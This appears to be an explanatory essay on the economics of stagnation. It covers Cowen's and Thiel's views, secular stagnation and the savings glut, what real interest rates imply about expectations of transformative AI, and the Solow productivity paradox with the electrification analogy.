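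In the table, growth in median income fell by 2.0 points after 1973, while growth in GDP per family fell by 0.9. Slower growth in the whole economy could therefore explain roughly half, or a little less, of the slowdown in median income. For the rest, Econlib (2011) suggested immigration and changes in marriage and family structure, and proposed renaming the Great Stagnation the Great Redistribution. Erik Brynjolfsson told Solman that technology was advancing too fast for many workers to keep up. He said new machines raised the pay of skilled people and hurt those with a high-school education, so median income stagnated while total wealth grew. He and Cowen drew opposite conclusions about technology from the same income figures.

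Cowen had an explanation for why a lack of good inventions might hurt middle incomes more than the average. He summed it up by saying that recent innovation is "more geared to private goods than to public goods" (quoted in the blog Rantings of Grumpy Old Guy, 2011). His clearest example was finance, where he thought clever people had mostly found new ways to keep their winnings and pass their losses to others. The kind of innovation could therefore affect how income is distributed, but, as Henderson complained, Cowen gave examples and no aggregate data.

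Productivity is better evidence of a slowdown in technology than middle incomes are, because it does not depend on who receives the income. Productivity growth also slowed after 1973, but it recovered almost completely between 1995 and 2004, so Cowen's account of a single forty-year stagnation fits middle incomes better than technology.

Cowen suspected that GDP overstated how well the economy was doing. Statisticians value much of education and health care at what it costs, and he thought much of this spending produced benefits worth less than it cost. Gordon also believed that the true slowdown was worse than the recorded one, though for a different reason. Either could be right, but neither gives a figure that could be added to the recorded slowdown.

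### Enjoyment without revenue

The internet was the obvious counterexample. Cowen agreed that it was a major invention and that people got a great deal of pleasure from it, but he argued that it produced little revenue and few jobs. The car industry had needed a great many workers, whereas Solman reported that the iPod had created fewer than 14,000 American jobs, and that Google employed 20,000 people and Twitter 300. In a passage that Klein quotes, Cowen wrote that the big technological gains were coming in "revenue-deficient sectors".

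An industry affects total output in proportion to its size. If an industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy doubles its output, the total rises by 1 percent. A free service whose only revenue comes from a few advertisements hardly appears in the total. Cowen thought this had practical consequences, because households and governments had borrowed on the assumption that incomes would keep rising as they had in the 1960s, and governments can't tax the enjoyment people get from free services like Wikipedia.

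Henderson answered that people who get something valuable for almost nothing are better off, and that median income understates their gains. He also accused Cowen of treating the internet mainly as something people use at home, when airlines, shops and their suppliers were using it to cut costs. The second objection is more damaging to a thesis about productivity, because such savings raise measured output per hour across the economy. They probably contributed to the revival of the late 1990s. Cowen later had a better answer about the free benefits. He told Baskin in January 2023 that, by Chad Syverson's calculations, adding them to the productivity figures closes at most a third of the gap.

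The job counts are weaker evidence than the revenue figures. A firm that serves millions of people with 300 employees has a very productive workforce. Its small staff may help explain high unemployment in 2011, but it doesn't suggest that technological progress had slowed.

### Why the plateau would end

Cowen said the American economy was on a plateau, and told Shaffer that further scientific breakthroughs would come, "probably in our lifetimes". He expected them partly because electricity had taken a few decades to transform the economy, and in 2011 the internet had existed in mature form for only about ten years. Organisations still treated it as an add-on. He argued that the stagnation would end once they had rebuilt themselves around it, and predicted that this would happen within twenty years, though not in the next few. He also expected China to start contributing inventions of its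 own. An early review on Econlib (2011) objected that median income worldwide was growing well, but Cowen's subject was the technological frontier, and countries such as China and India were mostly catching up by adopting what rich countries already had.

Cowen and Gordon disagree most clearly about how much the internet had left to contribute. Gordon thought that businesses had finished replacing paper with networked computers by about 2005 and could not do it twice, which would mean that the internet's contribution was over before Cowen wrote his book. Cowen thought that businesses had barely begun, so most of the contribution would still be to come. His view is close to that of Brynjolfsson, who told Solman that Cowen was looking at mature technologies and ignoring those that were only starting to spread.

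Klein found the hopeful ending the least satisfactory part of the book and called it "little more than a loose assertion". He was also unconvinced by Cowen's main proposal, that Americans should give scientists more respect, and favored paying them more. The comparison with electricity is a reason to expect some delay between an invention and its benefits, but it doesn't explain why the benefits should arrive by 2031.

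### Capable machines, ordinary wages

In the sequel, *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted that machine intelligence would reshape the labour market. One of his models was freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers, and a person working with a program could at the time still beat the best program alone. He expected pay to depend increasingly on whether a person could improve on a machine's work in this way. He thought perhaps 10 to 15 percent of Americans would become very rich. Most of the others would have low or stagnant earnings but would be compensated by cheap goods and free entertainment. Some would live in makeshift settlements where rents were low.

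Cowen also expected intelligent machines to become very good at research. So one of the best-known stagnationists was predicting very capable AI in 2013, a year before Gordon dismissed the robot Baxter. But Cowen did not model how such machines would affect growth, and the book is mainly about who would earn what. He has since argued that AI will speed up growth only gradually.

The second book weakens an argument in the first. In 2011 Cowen used slow growth in median income as evidence that technology had slowed, but two years later he forecast rapid technological progress with continued stagnation in ordinary incomes. That combination is surely possible, so median income is not a good measure of technological progress. The chess example is also out of date, because programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds almost nothing.

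### Peter Thiel on bits and atoms

Cowen dedicated *The Great Stagnation* to Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and early Facebook investor. When Kling (2011) remarked that the two men sounded alike, Cowen replied in the comments that he credited Thiel in the book. Thiel had been making the argument since about 2008, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014). Thiel thought impressive advances in computing had hidden disappointing ones in energy, transport, medicine and space travel. His venture capital firm's manifesto begins with a complaint about Twitter, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters" (quoted in Wang, *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*).

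In a public conversation with Cowen in 2015, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Thiel described this as stagnation in the world of atoms, not bits. He put much of the blame on regulation. Starting a software company might cost perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug past the Food and Drug Administration cost around a billion dollars. He argued that failure then led to more failure, because no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering. If he is right, some of Cowen's low-hanging fruit remains, but the law keeps people from picking it. That diagnosis is more hopeful than Gordon's and gives governments more to do than Cowen's.

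Regulation may well explain why software advanced faster than medicine, but it is harder to show from Thiel's evidence that technology as a whole had slowed. In a 2011 essay quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he inferred slow technological progress from stagnant incomes, though he acknowledged that other factors could interfere. This inference has the same weakness as Cowen's. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects instead that small improvements and new combinations of existing technologies often add up to large changes. That is plausible, but such changes should eventually raise productivity, and in the 2010s they had not.

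Thiel was also an early funder of work on an AI takeoff. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to make sure that machines smarter than people would be safe. In 2006 Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among the institute's major donors. In the winter of 2013, after his stagnation essay, Thiel offered to match up to $250,000 in donations, according to MIRI.

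He explained his reasons in *Technology Is at the Center*, a Reason interview at the second summit. He wanted to support work whose benefits would be spread across all of humanity but were 20 to 40 years away, too far off for any company to profit from. He used "the Singularity" to mean technological change so fast that nobody could extrapolate past it. He would not put a probability on it and said only that the potential existed.

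At the 2009 summit, Thiel presented stagnation as a reason to want advanced machines sooner. He asked the audience which dangers worried them, such as killer robots or runaway biotechnology, and then suggested that the worst might be a Singularity that took too long to arrive. According to The New Atlantis, which reported the talk as it happened, he said that real wages had not risen since 1973 and that the financial crisis was really a crisis of technology, because lenders and borrowers had both counted on growth that did not come.

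In a 2015 conversation, Cowen called AI "slightly overhyped" and thought it was further away than most people believed. Self-driving cars, the usual example, might replace 1 percent of the workforce and raise productivity by a few percent over a decade, or a few tenths of a point a year. His stagnation thesis is compatible with a later AI takeoff, since it describes the decades after 1973. He gave a talk on the Great Stagnation at the 2011 Singularity Summit and debated it there with Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute.

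### Slow growth as a sign of success

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, accepted that growth had slowed but denied that this was a failure. In *Fully Grown: Why a Stagnant Economy Is a Sign of Success* (2020), he examined why growth in American GDP per person had fallen from about 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1 percent since. He attributed roughly two thirds of the fall to human capital, meaning the amount of work people do and the education and experience they bring to it. Families had become smaller, so the population was ageing and a smaller share of it was working, and schooling could not keep expanding as it had. He attributed another part of the fall to the shift of spending towards services such as health care, where productivity grows slowly. Vollrath regarded both smaller families and the shift to services as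 results of prosperity, because people have fewer children when they have more freedom to choose and spend more on services when goods have become cheap.

Cowen had said something similar in 2011, when he told Shaffer that further progress was hard partly because the country had already done so well, and that there were no villains in his story. Vollrath also shared Cowen's view of household technology. Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* describes a later discussion with Cowen in which Vollrath suggested that a new iPhone cannot matter to people as much as electricity and indoor plumbing mattered to their grandparents.

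*Fully Grown* is more convincing on GDP per person than on productivity. Fewer workers and shorter hours reduce GDP per person but not output per hour, and the same is true of Gordon's demographic headwind. Workers' skills kept improving at about the old pace, and much of the slowdown in output per hour came from total factor productivity (TFP). The shift to services that Vollrath describes can explain some of the TFP slowdown, and Cowen's and Gordon's claims about technology may help explain the rest.

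### The signs of 2020

In October 2020 Cowen wrote a newspaper column, *It's getting better and worse at the same time*, on how anyone would know that the stagnation was ending. He suggested that it might be ending when people were most upset, because most people dislike change even when it benefits them.

A month later, Cowen reproduced a list of promising signs in *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. The list included the first working mRNA vaccine, a SpaceX launch, electric cars, Apple's M1 chip and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Cowen added cheap solar power and remote work. In 2011 he had predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years, and he now wrote that this prediction was "no longer looking so absurd".

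He was more specific in December, in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020). He thought the stagnation was almost certainly over in the biomedical sciences, where researchers also had a possible malaria vaccine, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, and DeepMind's use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Many of these advances depended on new computing methods, so he expected more to follow. He also saw progress in energy, which tends to make other advances possible. He was less sure about the rest of the economy. Scientists still had to specialise too narrowly and deal with too much bureaucracy, obstacles he had described in a paper with Ben Southwood, and the country might become complacent again after the pandemic.

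Cowen offered TFP as a quick test of his forecast and thought it might grow by 5 percent or more in 2021, the highest rate ever. But he admitted that the official figures would miss much of this growth. When a vaccine lets people return to work, output and hours rise together, and the standard calculation attributes the gain to labour even though science made it possible. Official TFP was therefore a poor test of his forecast, and he also said that a few years of high growth would not prove a lasting change.

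His public position became firmer in the following months. In a TED interview of May 2021, *The end of our 50-year stagnation*, he argued that breakthroughs in science and medicine were bringing in a new era of innovation. The Economist's *Why a dawn of technological optimism is breaking* was similar but more cautious, and gave the recent run of discoveries as one of three reasons to think the stagnation might be ending. At this stage, Cowen mostly listed AI as one promising technology among many and as a tool for biologists. By the time he spoke to Baskin in January 2023, he considered the stagnation over and named large language models as another breakthrough.

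## Was the problem too little demand rather than too little invention?

Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, explained slow growth without assuming that technology had let anyone down. An economy can leave workers and machines idle because nobody buys enough of what they could make. Economists usually regard this as a problem that comes with a recession and goes with the recovery. Summers suggested that it could last for decades, and he revived an old name for it, secular stagnation. ("Secular" here means lasting over the long run.)

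### Hansen's missing investment

According to Backhouse and Boianovsky (2015), the economist Alvin Hansen first used the phrase "secular stagnation" in passing in 1934. He developed the idea in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). By then the Depression had lasted most of a decade, and the latest recovery had failed before reaching full employment. Hansen described secular stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that feed on themselves.

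Hansen argued that an economy can stay at full employment only if firms invest as much as households want to save. If they invest less, total spending falls short and people lose their jobs. In the nineteenth century, a growing population, new territory and new inventions gave firms reasons to invest. The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing only half as fast in the 1930s, and the frontier had closed. Hansen estimated very roughly that population growth had accounted for 60 percent of American capital formation in the late nineteenth century.

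Slower growth can greatly reduce the need for investment. Suppose an economy needs capital worth three years of output. If output grows 4 percent a year, firms must add capital worth 12 percent of output each year, but if it grows 2 percent, they need to add only 6 percent. If households still try to save 12 percent, firms have no use for half of that saving.

Only invention remained, so Hansen wanted technology to advance faster than before. He noted that even a very large industry stops absorbing extra saving once it stops growing, as the railways had, and he saw no new industry of that size in the 1930s. He therefore saw too little invention as one cause of too little demand. He also accepted public spending as a remedy, but wanted the government to taper it off as the economy approached full employment because he feared rising costs.

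The forecast failed badly. The baby boom and rapid technological progress followed the war, and investment was strong.

### Summers's version

In a speech on 8 November 2013, published as *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer*, Summers (2013) described two puzzles. Before 2007, Americans had easy money, careless lending and inflated house prices, yet unemployment was not remarkably low and inflation was subdued. After the financial panic ended in 2009, the economy failed to bounce back. Summers compared the panic to a power failure, after which factories should work harder than usual to refill their warehouses. But four years after the panic ended, the share of adults in work had not risen.

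He said both puzzles would make sense if the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) consistent with full employment had fallen to minus 2 or minus 3 percent in the mid-2000s. He was tentative and told the audience that "this may all be madness".

Normally the interest rate keeps saving and investment in balance. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, the rate falls, which makes saving less attractive and more projects profitable. But a central bank cannot push the nominal rate far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. With inflation at 2 percent, the real rate therefore has a floor of about minus 2 percent. If the real rate needed to balance saving and investment is lower than that, people still want to save too much even after the central bank has cut the rate as far as it can. Firms cannot sell everything they are able to make, so they cut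 output and jobs. Incomes fall until people save only as much as firms invest, and output stays at that lower level.

In a simple example, an economy can produce 100 at full employment. At a real interest rate of zero, people want to save 20 and firms want to invest 14. Each percentage point cut from the rate lowers desired saving by 1 and raises desired investment by 1, so the two are equal at minus 3 percent. People also save 0.4 less for each unit of income they lose, while investment depends only on the rate.

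| Inflation, percent | Lowest possible real rate, percent | Desired saving at full employment | Desired investment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 17 | 17 | 100 |
| 2 | −2 | 18 | 16 | 95 |
| 1 | −1 | 19 | 15 | 90 |

With 2 percent inflation, people want to save 2 more than firms invest. Output has to fall by 5 to reduce saving by that much (0.4 × 5 = 2). The last row is worse because lower inflation raises the floor on real interest rates. This is a real danger because a weak economy tends to push inflation down.

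There are three ways to make up the missing demand in the example. The central bank can aim for 3 percent inflation, the government can borrow 2 and spend it, or a bubble can lead people to spend 2 more than they otherwise would. Summers thought bubbles had raised demand this way before 2007, but he preferred public investment in infrastructure.

### Why would the balancing rate fall?

Slower population growth is the oldest proposed explanation, for the reason Hansen gave. People who expect a long retirement may also save more, but they spend those savings once they retire, so ageing can first raise saving and later reduce it. Summers added that the leading industries now need less capital (Facebook needs much less than a steelmaker) and that capital goods have become cheaper. Cheaper capital goods could either lower or raise investment spending, because a firm can buy the same equipment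 for less money but may respond by buying a lot more.

Greater inequality raises desired saving because rich households save a larger share of their income. If 5 percent of national income moves from people who save 5 percent of their income to people who save 30 percent, desired saving rises by 1.25 percent of national income. In the example economy, that would lower the balancing rate by about 0.6 points. Slower innovation reduces desired investment because it gives firms fewer new things to invest in.

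This last cause brings Summers close to Gordon, who also used the phrase "secular stagnation". Gordon meant that the economy's capacity to produce was growing slowly, because of weaker innovation and his headwinds, whereas Summers meant that the economy was producing less than it could. In a British Academy lecture, the economic historian Kevin O'Rourke distinguished the two ideas and used the phrase only for the shortage of demand. He added that the hypothesis had always been at least as much a policy prescription as a prediction, since its supporters think that a government can end the shortage.

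In 2019, American unemployment fell to about 3.5 percent and nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, yet productivity growth was still far below its 1995–2004 rate. A simple shortage of customers can't explain this weak growth, because such a shortage should show up mainly as missing jobs and idle factories.

Weak demand could still have caused the problem indirectly. Summers argued that it eventually reduces what an economy can produce, because firms build less capacity and people who are out of work for years lose their skills. It may also reduce innovation. A new product that costs $10 million to develop and earns $1 on each sale is worth developing if the firm expects 11 million sales, but not if it expects 9 million. Low investment also delays the spread of new technology, because firms adopt much of it by buying new equipment.

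The slowdown began before the financial crisis, when, by Summers's own account, a bubble was still supplying the missing demand, so weak demand does not explain how it began. Weak demand probably made the slowdown worse later.

### Bernanke's global savings glut

Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, replied in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 2* (2015) that he doubted the balancing rate could stay negative for long. He argued that at a real rate of zero or below, almost any investment is profitable, even levelling the Rocky Mountains to save the fuel that trains and cars burn in climbing them. The example assumes that a builder can borrow at the government's rate for ever, and Bernanke conceded that risky borrowers may pay positive rates when safe rates are negative. Bruegel's *Secular stagnation and capital flows* (2015), a round-up of the exchange,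 lists further reasons why such a project might not be profitable, such as property taxes and insecure property rights.

Bernanke also disputed the history. Drawing on a study by James Hamilton and three co-authors, he pointed out that the technology bubble came too late in the 1990s boom to have caused most of it. The housing bubble added to demand, but high oil prices and a trade deficit of about 6 percent of output offset much of that increase. That would explain why the economy had not overheated, even if there was no lasting shortage of demand. Summers replied that unsustainable finance had driven a significant part of the 2003–2007 recovery. Equitable Growth's *The Current State of the Secular Stagnation-Savings Glut Debate* reproduces his remarks.

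Bernanke's main objection was that Summers had looked only at the United States. Americans with no good projects at home can invest abroad. That outflow weakens the dollar, which helps exporters and creates jobs. Secular stagnation in one country therefore requires poor returns nearly everywhere. In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 3*, Bernanke offered his own explanation, a global savings glut. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, governments in Asia had cut their borrowing and built up foreign reserves, and oil exporters were saving heavily. This money flowed into the United States, lowered interest rates and widened the trade deficit.

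The two men agreed that the world wanted to save more than it wanted to invest. They disagreed about how long this would last and what to do about it. If foreign governments had caused the glut of saving, diplomats could press them to change their policies, and interest rates would recover. Bernanke's figures only partly supported this explanation. The surpluses of emerging economies had shrunk since 2006, but the euro area's balance had improved by more than $300 billion, and rates had stayed low. He attributed most of the European change to recessions that he expected to end. Paul Krugman, whom Equitable Growth also quotes, thought it came from a basic weakness of European demand.

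Rachel and Summers (2019), in *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World*, answered the international objection by treating the industrial economies as a single block. They estimated that the block's neutral real rate, the one consistent with full employment and stable inflation, had fallen by at least 3 percentage points in a generation. Public debt absorbs private saving, and state pensions and health insurance give people less reason to save for old age or illness, so all three hold the rate up. Using estimates from other research and two models of their own, Rachel and Summers suggested that without these policies the rate might have fallen by as much as 7 points since the 1970s.

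That figure makes the shortage of demand look much larger than market rates did. But the figure depends on how strongly households would respond if pensions and public debt were smaller, and nobody has observed a rich economy without them.

### What inflation did to the thesis

Governments borrowed and spent enormous sums during the pandemic. American consumer prices then rose about 9 percent in the year to June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 percent by the middle of 2023. Unemployment stayed low throughout. Broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine caused part of the inflation, but in an economy with a persistent shortage of demand, such a large rate increase should have pushed unemployment up.

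Summers could fairly say that large public deficits were his remedy and that they had worked. He had warned early in 2021 that the stimulus was big enough to cause inflation. So the episode does not refute the claim that private demand is weak, but it does show that a government could end the shortage of demand quickly.

Persistently higher rates are more damaging to the thesis. The ten-year real rate was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), about 5 points above the upper figure in Summers's speech. Summers was describing a short-term rate, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The thesis as he first put it no longer describes the American economy. The 2019 version could survive if heavy government borrowing is keeping rates up, but that version is hard to test.

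### What a takeoff would do to interest rates

Economists also used low real rates as evidence about AI. In an early 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors could not be expecting an AI takeoff soon, because long-term rates would be much higher if they were.

Someone who earns $50,000 and expects 30 percent growth every year will earn about $690,000 in ten years. That person has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If most people think this way, borrowers outnumber lenders, and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

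r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how much they dislike having uneven consumption over time. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

The same conclusion holds if people expect AI to kill everyone, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Chow and his co-authors support this with studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. The evidence is thinner for borrowing, because people who borrow in expectation of a catastrophe still have to repay the debt if they survive.

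At the end of 2022, the thirty-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. The essay compares this with a model in which the economy grows 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI with an effect like that of the industrial revolution. When it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise growth jumps to 30 percent. The table gives the results for different arrival dates.

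| Assumed chance that transformative AI arrives | Points added to the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45 percent by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13.0 |

The third row uses a well-known forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Market rates were nothing like those in the last two rows, so investors clearly did not expect a takeoff within ten years. The argument is much weaker at ruling out modest probabilities. With no AI at all, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8 percent, 1.2 points above the actual rate. An error of that size could hide a 10 or even a 20 percent chance of a takeoff.

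*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a later version of the work, used inflation-linked bonds and forecasters' surveys from 89 countries to show that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. The paper also explains why share prices are a poor substitute for interest rates as a guide to expected growth. Fast growth raises companies' future profits, but the higher interest rate makes those profits worth less today.

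### Would rates really rise?

Chow and his co-authors expected the objection that only a few people would get rich. They replied that the wealthiest people have the most influence on interest rates, and that growth of 30 percent could hardly bypass everyone else.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Suppose an investor sees an even chance of two outcomes over the next ten years. Either her consumption grows 30 percent a year, or AI takes her job and her consumption halves. On average, she expects to consume about seven times as much as she does now. But an extra dollar is worth most to her if she loses her job, so she wants to save. With the values of ρ and σ used above, she would lend at a real rate of about 0.6 percent, compared with 3 percent if she simply expected 2 percent growth. Low rates are therefore compatible with a high probability of a takeoff if investors also fear large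 personal losses. The essay did test a chance that the economy stops growing, and rates still rose by about 2 points, but that is a much milder threat than losing half of one's income.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brings goods that don't exist yet, such as treatments that add healthy decades to life, people might save heavily to afford them. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth because it will give them an advantage once AI arrives, so they accept lower returns on productive capital. Interest rates in this model still rise well before AI arrives, which supports the original prediction, though for a different reason.

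Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, measured bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released major models. Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Inflation-linked bonds behaved similarly. In their model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought both extinction and boundless abundance less likely. The model can't separate those two extremes because money is useless after either one. A change in uncertainty did not seem to explain the fall.

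If they are right, investors took AI seriously but found each release a little disappointing. But fifteen dates is a small sample, and bond yields moved a lot in those years for reasons unrelated to AI. Yields also began falling before the releases, which could mean that news leaked early or that something else was pushing them down.

Real rates have since risen. The ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and about 1.3 points higher by December 2026. Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, finds that the nominal ten-year yield rose 0.90 points over the past year and that the real component accounts for all of the rise. Taken at face value, the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 would imply that expected annual growth has also risen by 1.3 points. That would be a large change in expectations by the standards of the stagnation debate, but tiny compared with a takeoff.

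Expected growth is only one possible cause of higher real interest rates. Government deficits, heavy business investment and a central bank fighting inflation also raise them. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports the housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three models of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields. In these models, higher expected short-term rates account for much of the rise, but this doesn't explain why investors expect higher rates.

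Comparing yields across maturities is more informative. In early December 2026 the government paid 4.86 percent on two-year bonds and 5.07 percent on ten-year bonds. These yields imply a rate of roughly 5.1 percent for the eight years from the end of 2028, only about a quarter of a point more than for the two years before. If investors were confident that explosive growth would begin in the early 2030s, and did not expect to lose from it, they would demand much higher rates for those years.

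## Why did computers not show up in the productivity statistics?

By the mid-1980s, American firms had spent billions of dollars on computers, yet output per hour was growing at about half its postwar rate. In July 1987 Robert Solow, the MIT economist behind the standard growth model, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Solow's *New York Times Book Review* article *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987) reviewed a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable machines had revolutionized the factory, but said they did not need to show any break in productivity growth because the outcome would depend on how well firms used the machines. Solow called this a "cop-out". He thought they were embarrassed, like everyone else, that an apparent technological revolution had come with slower productivity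 growth everywhere, even in Japan. His remark that the computer age could be seen everywhere but in the productivity statistics, now known as the Solow paradox, was partly a complaint that no productivity figure could contradict their claim.

Economists have offered four main explanations. There may have been too few computers to matter, the gains may have needed decades to arrive, statisticians may have missed them, or the gains may have been small.

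### Too few computers to matter

In growth accounting, a type of capital contributes to growth in proportion to its share of national income. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, found that the stock of computers in American business grew 27.6 percent a year between 1970 and 1992, after adjusting for quality, but that computers earned only 0.6 percent of business income. Their contribution was therefore about

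0.006 × 27.6 ≈ 0.16 percentage points a year

Business output grew 2.77 percent a year over the same period, so computers accounted for about 6 percent of its growth. Their share of income was tiny because they made up only 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings, even in 1993. The share would have been smaller still if computers did not go out of date so fast. A dollar's worth of computers lost about 24 cents of its value each year, so it had to earn about 37 cents a year to be worth buying, compared with 15 cents for other capital. After subtracting this loss of value, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution of computers to the growth of net output at 0.06 percentage points.

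They also tested whether computers might be much more productive than this method assumes. A study of 367 large firms by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt implied that a dollar's worth of computers earned 81 cents a year. At that return, computers would have added 0.35 points a year to growth in 1987–91. Including software and the staff who run the machines might double the basic figure. These estimates are all small next to the slowdown of about one and a half points in the early 1970s.

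This is a good answer to Solow's remark, because computers were not yet everywhere in the sense that matters for growth. But it doesn't explain why growth from everything else had fallen so far. It was also a poor guide to the future. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel predicted that heavy spending on computers would probably not raise growth much, because computers would remain a small share of the capital stock. Business investment in computers then more than quadrupled in four years. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware contributed about 0.6 points a year to growth in 1996–99, up from a quarter of a point in the first half of the decade. With software and communication equipment, the total was 1.1 points.

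### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared computers with electricity in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, restates the chronology of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors provided less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share rose to about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and passed 50 percent only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged that decade, some forty years after Edison's stations opened.

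Factory owners had to rearrange their plants as well as buy electric motors. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners built these factories several floors high around the engine, according to History News Network's account of David's paper. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change to electricity into three stages. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Then they arranged the machines in groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally, they removed the shafts and gave every machine a motor.

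Only the last stage of electrification let managers put machines wherever the work required, which made effective assembly lines possible. Electric drive saved a little energy from the start, but most of the benefit came from redesigning the factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the redesigned factories saved fixed capital and raised output per worker across a wide range of industries.

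Even after owners know how to use a technology, its effect on average productivity depends on how many of them switch each year. New methods tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. David showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on total factor productivity (TFP) growth only after it has spread more than halfway. In 1990 computers supplied 13.8 percent of the services of American business equipment, so on this measure they had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1904. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam also came only later, after 1830, because few industries used it at first (summarised in an IMF article, 2025).

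The history makes a long delay believable, but the evidence has gaps. David found that industries that adopted individual motors tended to have faster productivity growth in the 1920s. Evidence from individual factories would be stronger, but it is scarce because the original census records no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains. Jack Triplett, an economist at Brookings, objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices ever did, so the two technologies might spread at very different speeds. David replied that the price of electricity had also fallen quickly in some periods, by 10 percent a year in 1912–20, and that in both cases the difficulty of reorganising work determined the pace.

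Evidence from firms that bought computers is more direct. In a later study, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that investments in information technology produced small productivity gains within a year and much larger gains over longer periods, with a peak after about seven years. Firms that install large planning systems usually spend several times as much on training and new procedures as on the hardware and software. A seven-year delay is much shorter than the forty years it took to electrify factories, but it applies to a single investment, and firms kept making new ones.

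### Output that the statistics miss

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If they overstate inflation by one percentage point a year, they understate productivity growth by the same amount. They are most likely to overstate inflation when products change quickly. Americans could choose from 5 styles of running shoe in the early 1970s and 285 in the late 1990s, and no price index can easily measure the value of that choice. Statisticians also tend to add a new product to the index only after it has become popular, so they miss its steepest price cuts.

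The error could be large. In the 1990s an official commission under the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 points a year. But the error can explain a slowdown only if it grew over time. David tested this by assuming an error of 1.1 points after 1966 and none before, the assumption most favourable to this explanation. In the figures he used, TFP growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 percent in 1966–89. His correction raises the later figure to 1.14 percent, still below the earlier rate.

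David also considered whether the economy had shifted towards activities that are hard to measure. Construction, trade, finance and other services grew from about half of private output to about 60 percent, but this shift accounted for less than 12 percent of the slowdown in labour productivity. He thought that the faster arrival of new products might explain more, though his evidence came mainly from supermarkets.

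After 2004 the argument moved to smartphones and to free services such as search engines and social networks. Economists including Joel Mokyr and Martin Feldstein thought the statistics missed such benefits and so made the slowdown look worse than it was. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, report that several studies using different methods and data found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown. These included one by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf and another by Syverson. Gordon pointed out that GDP had also missed much of the value of earlier inventions.

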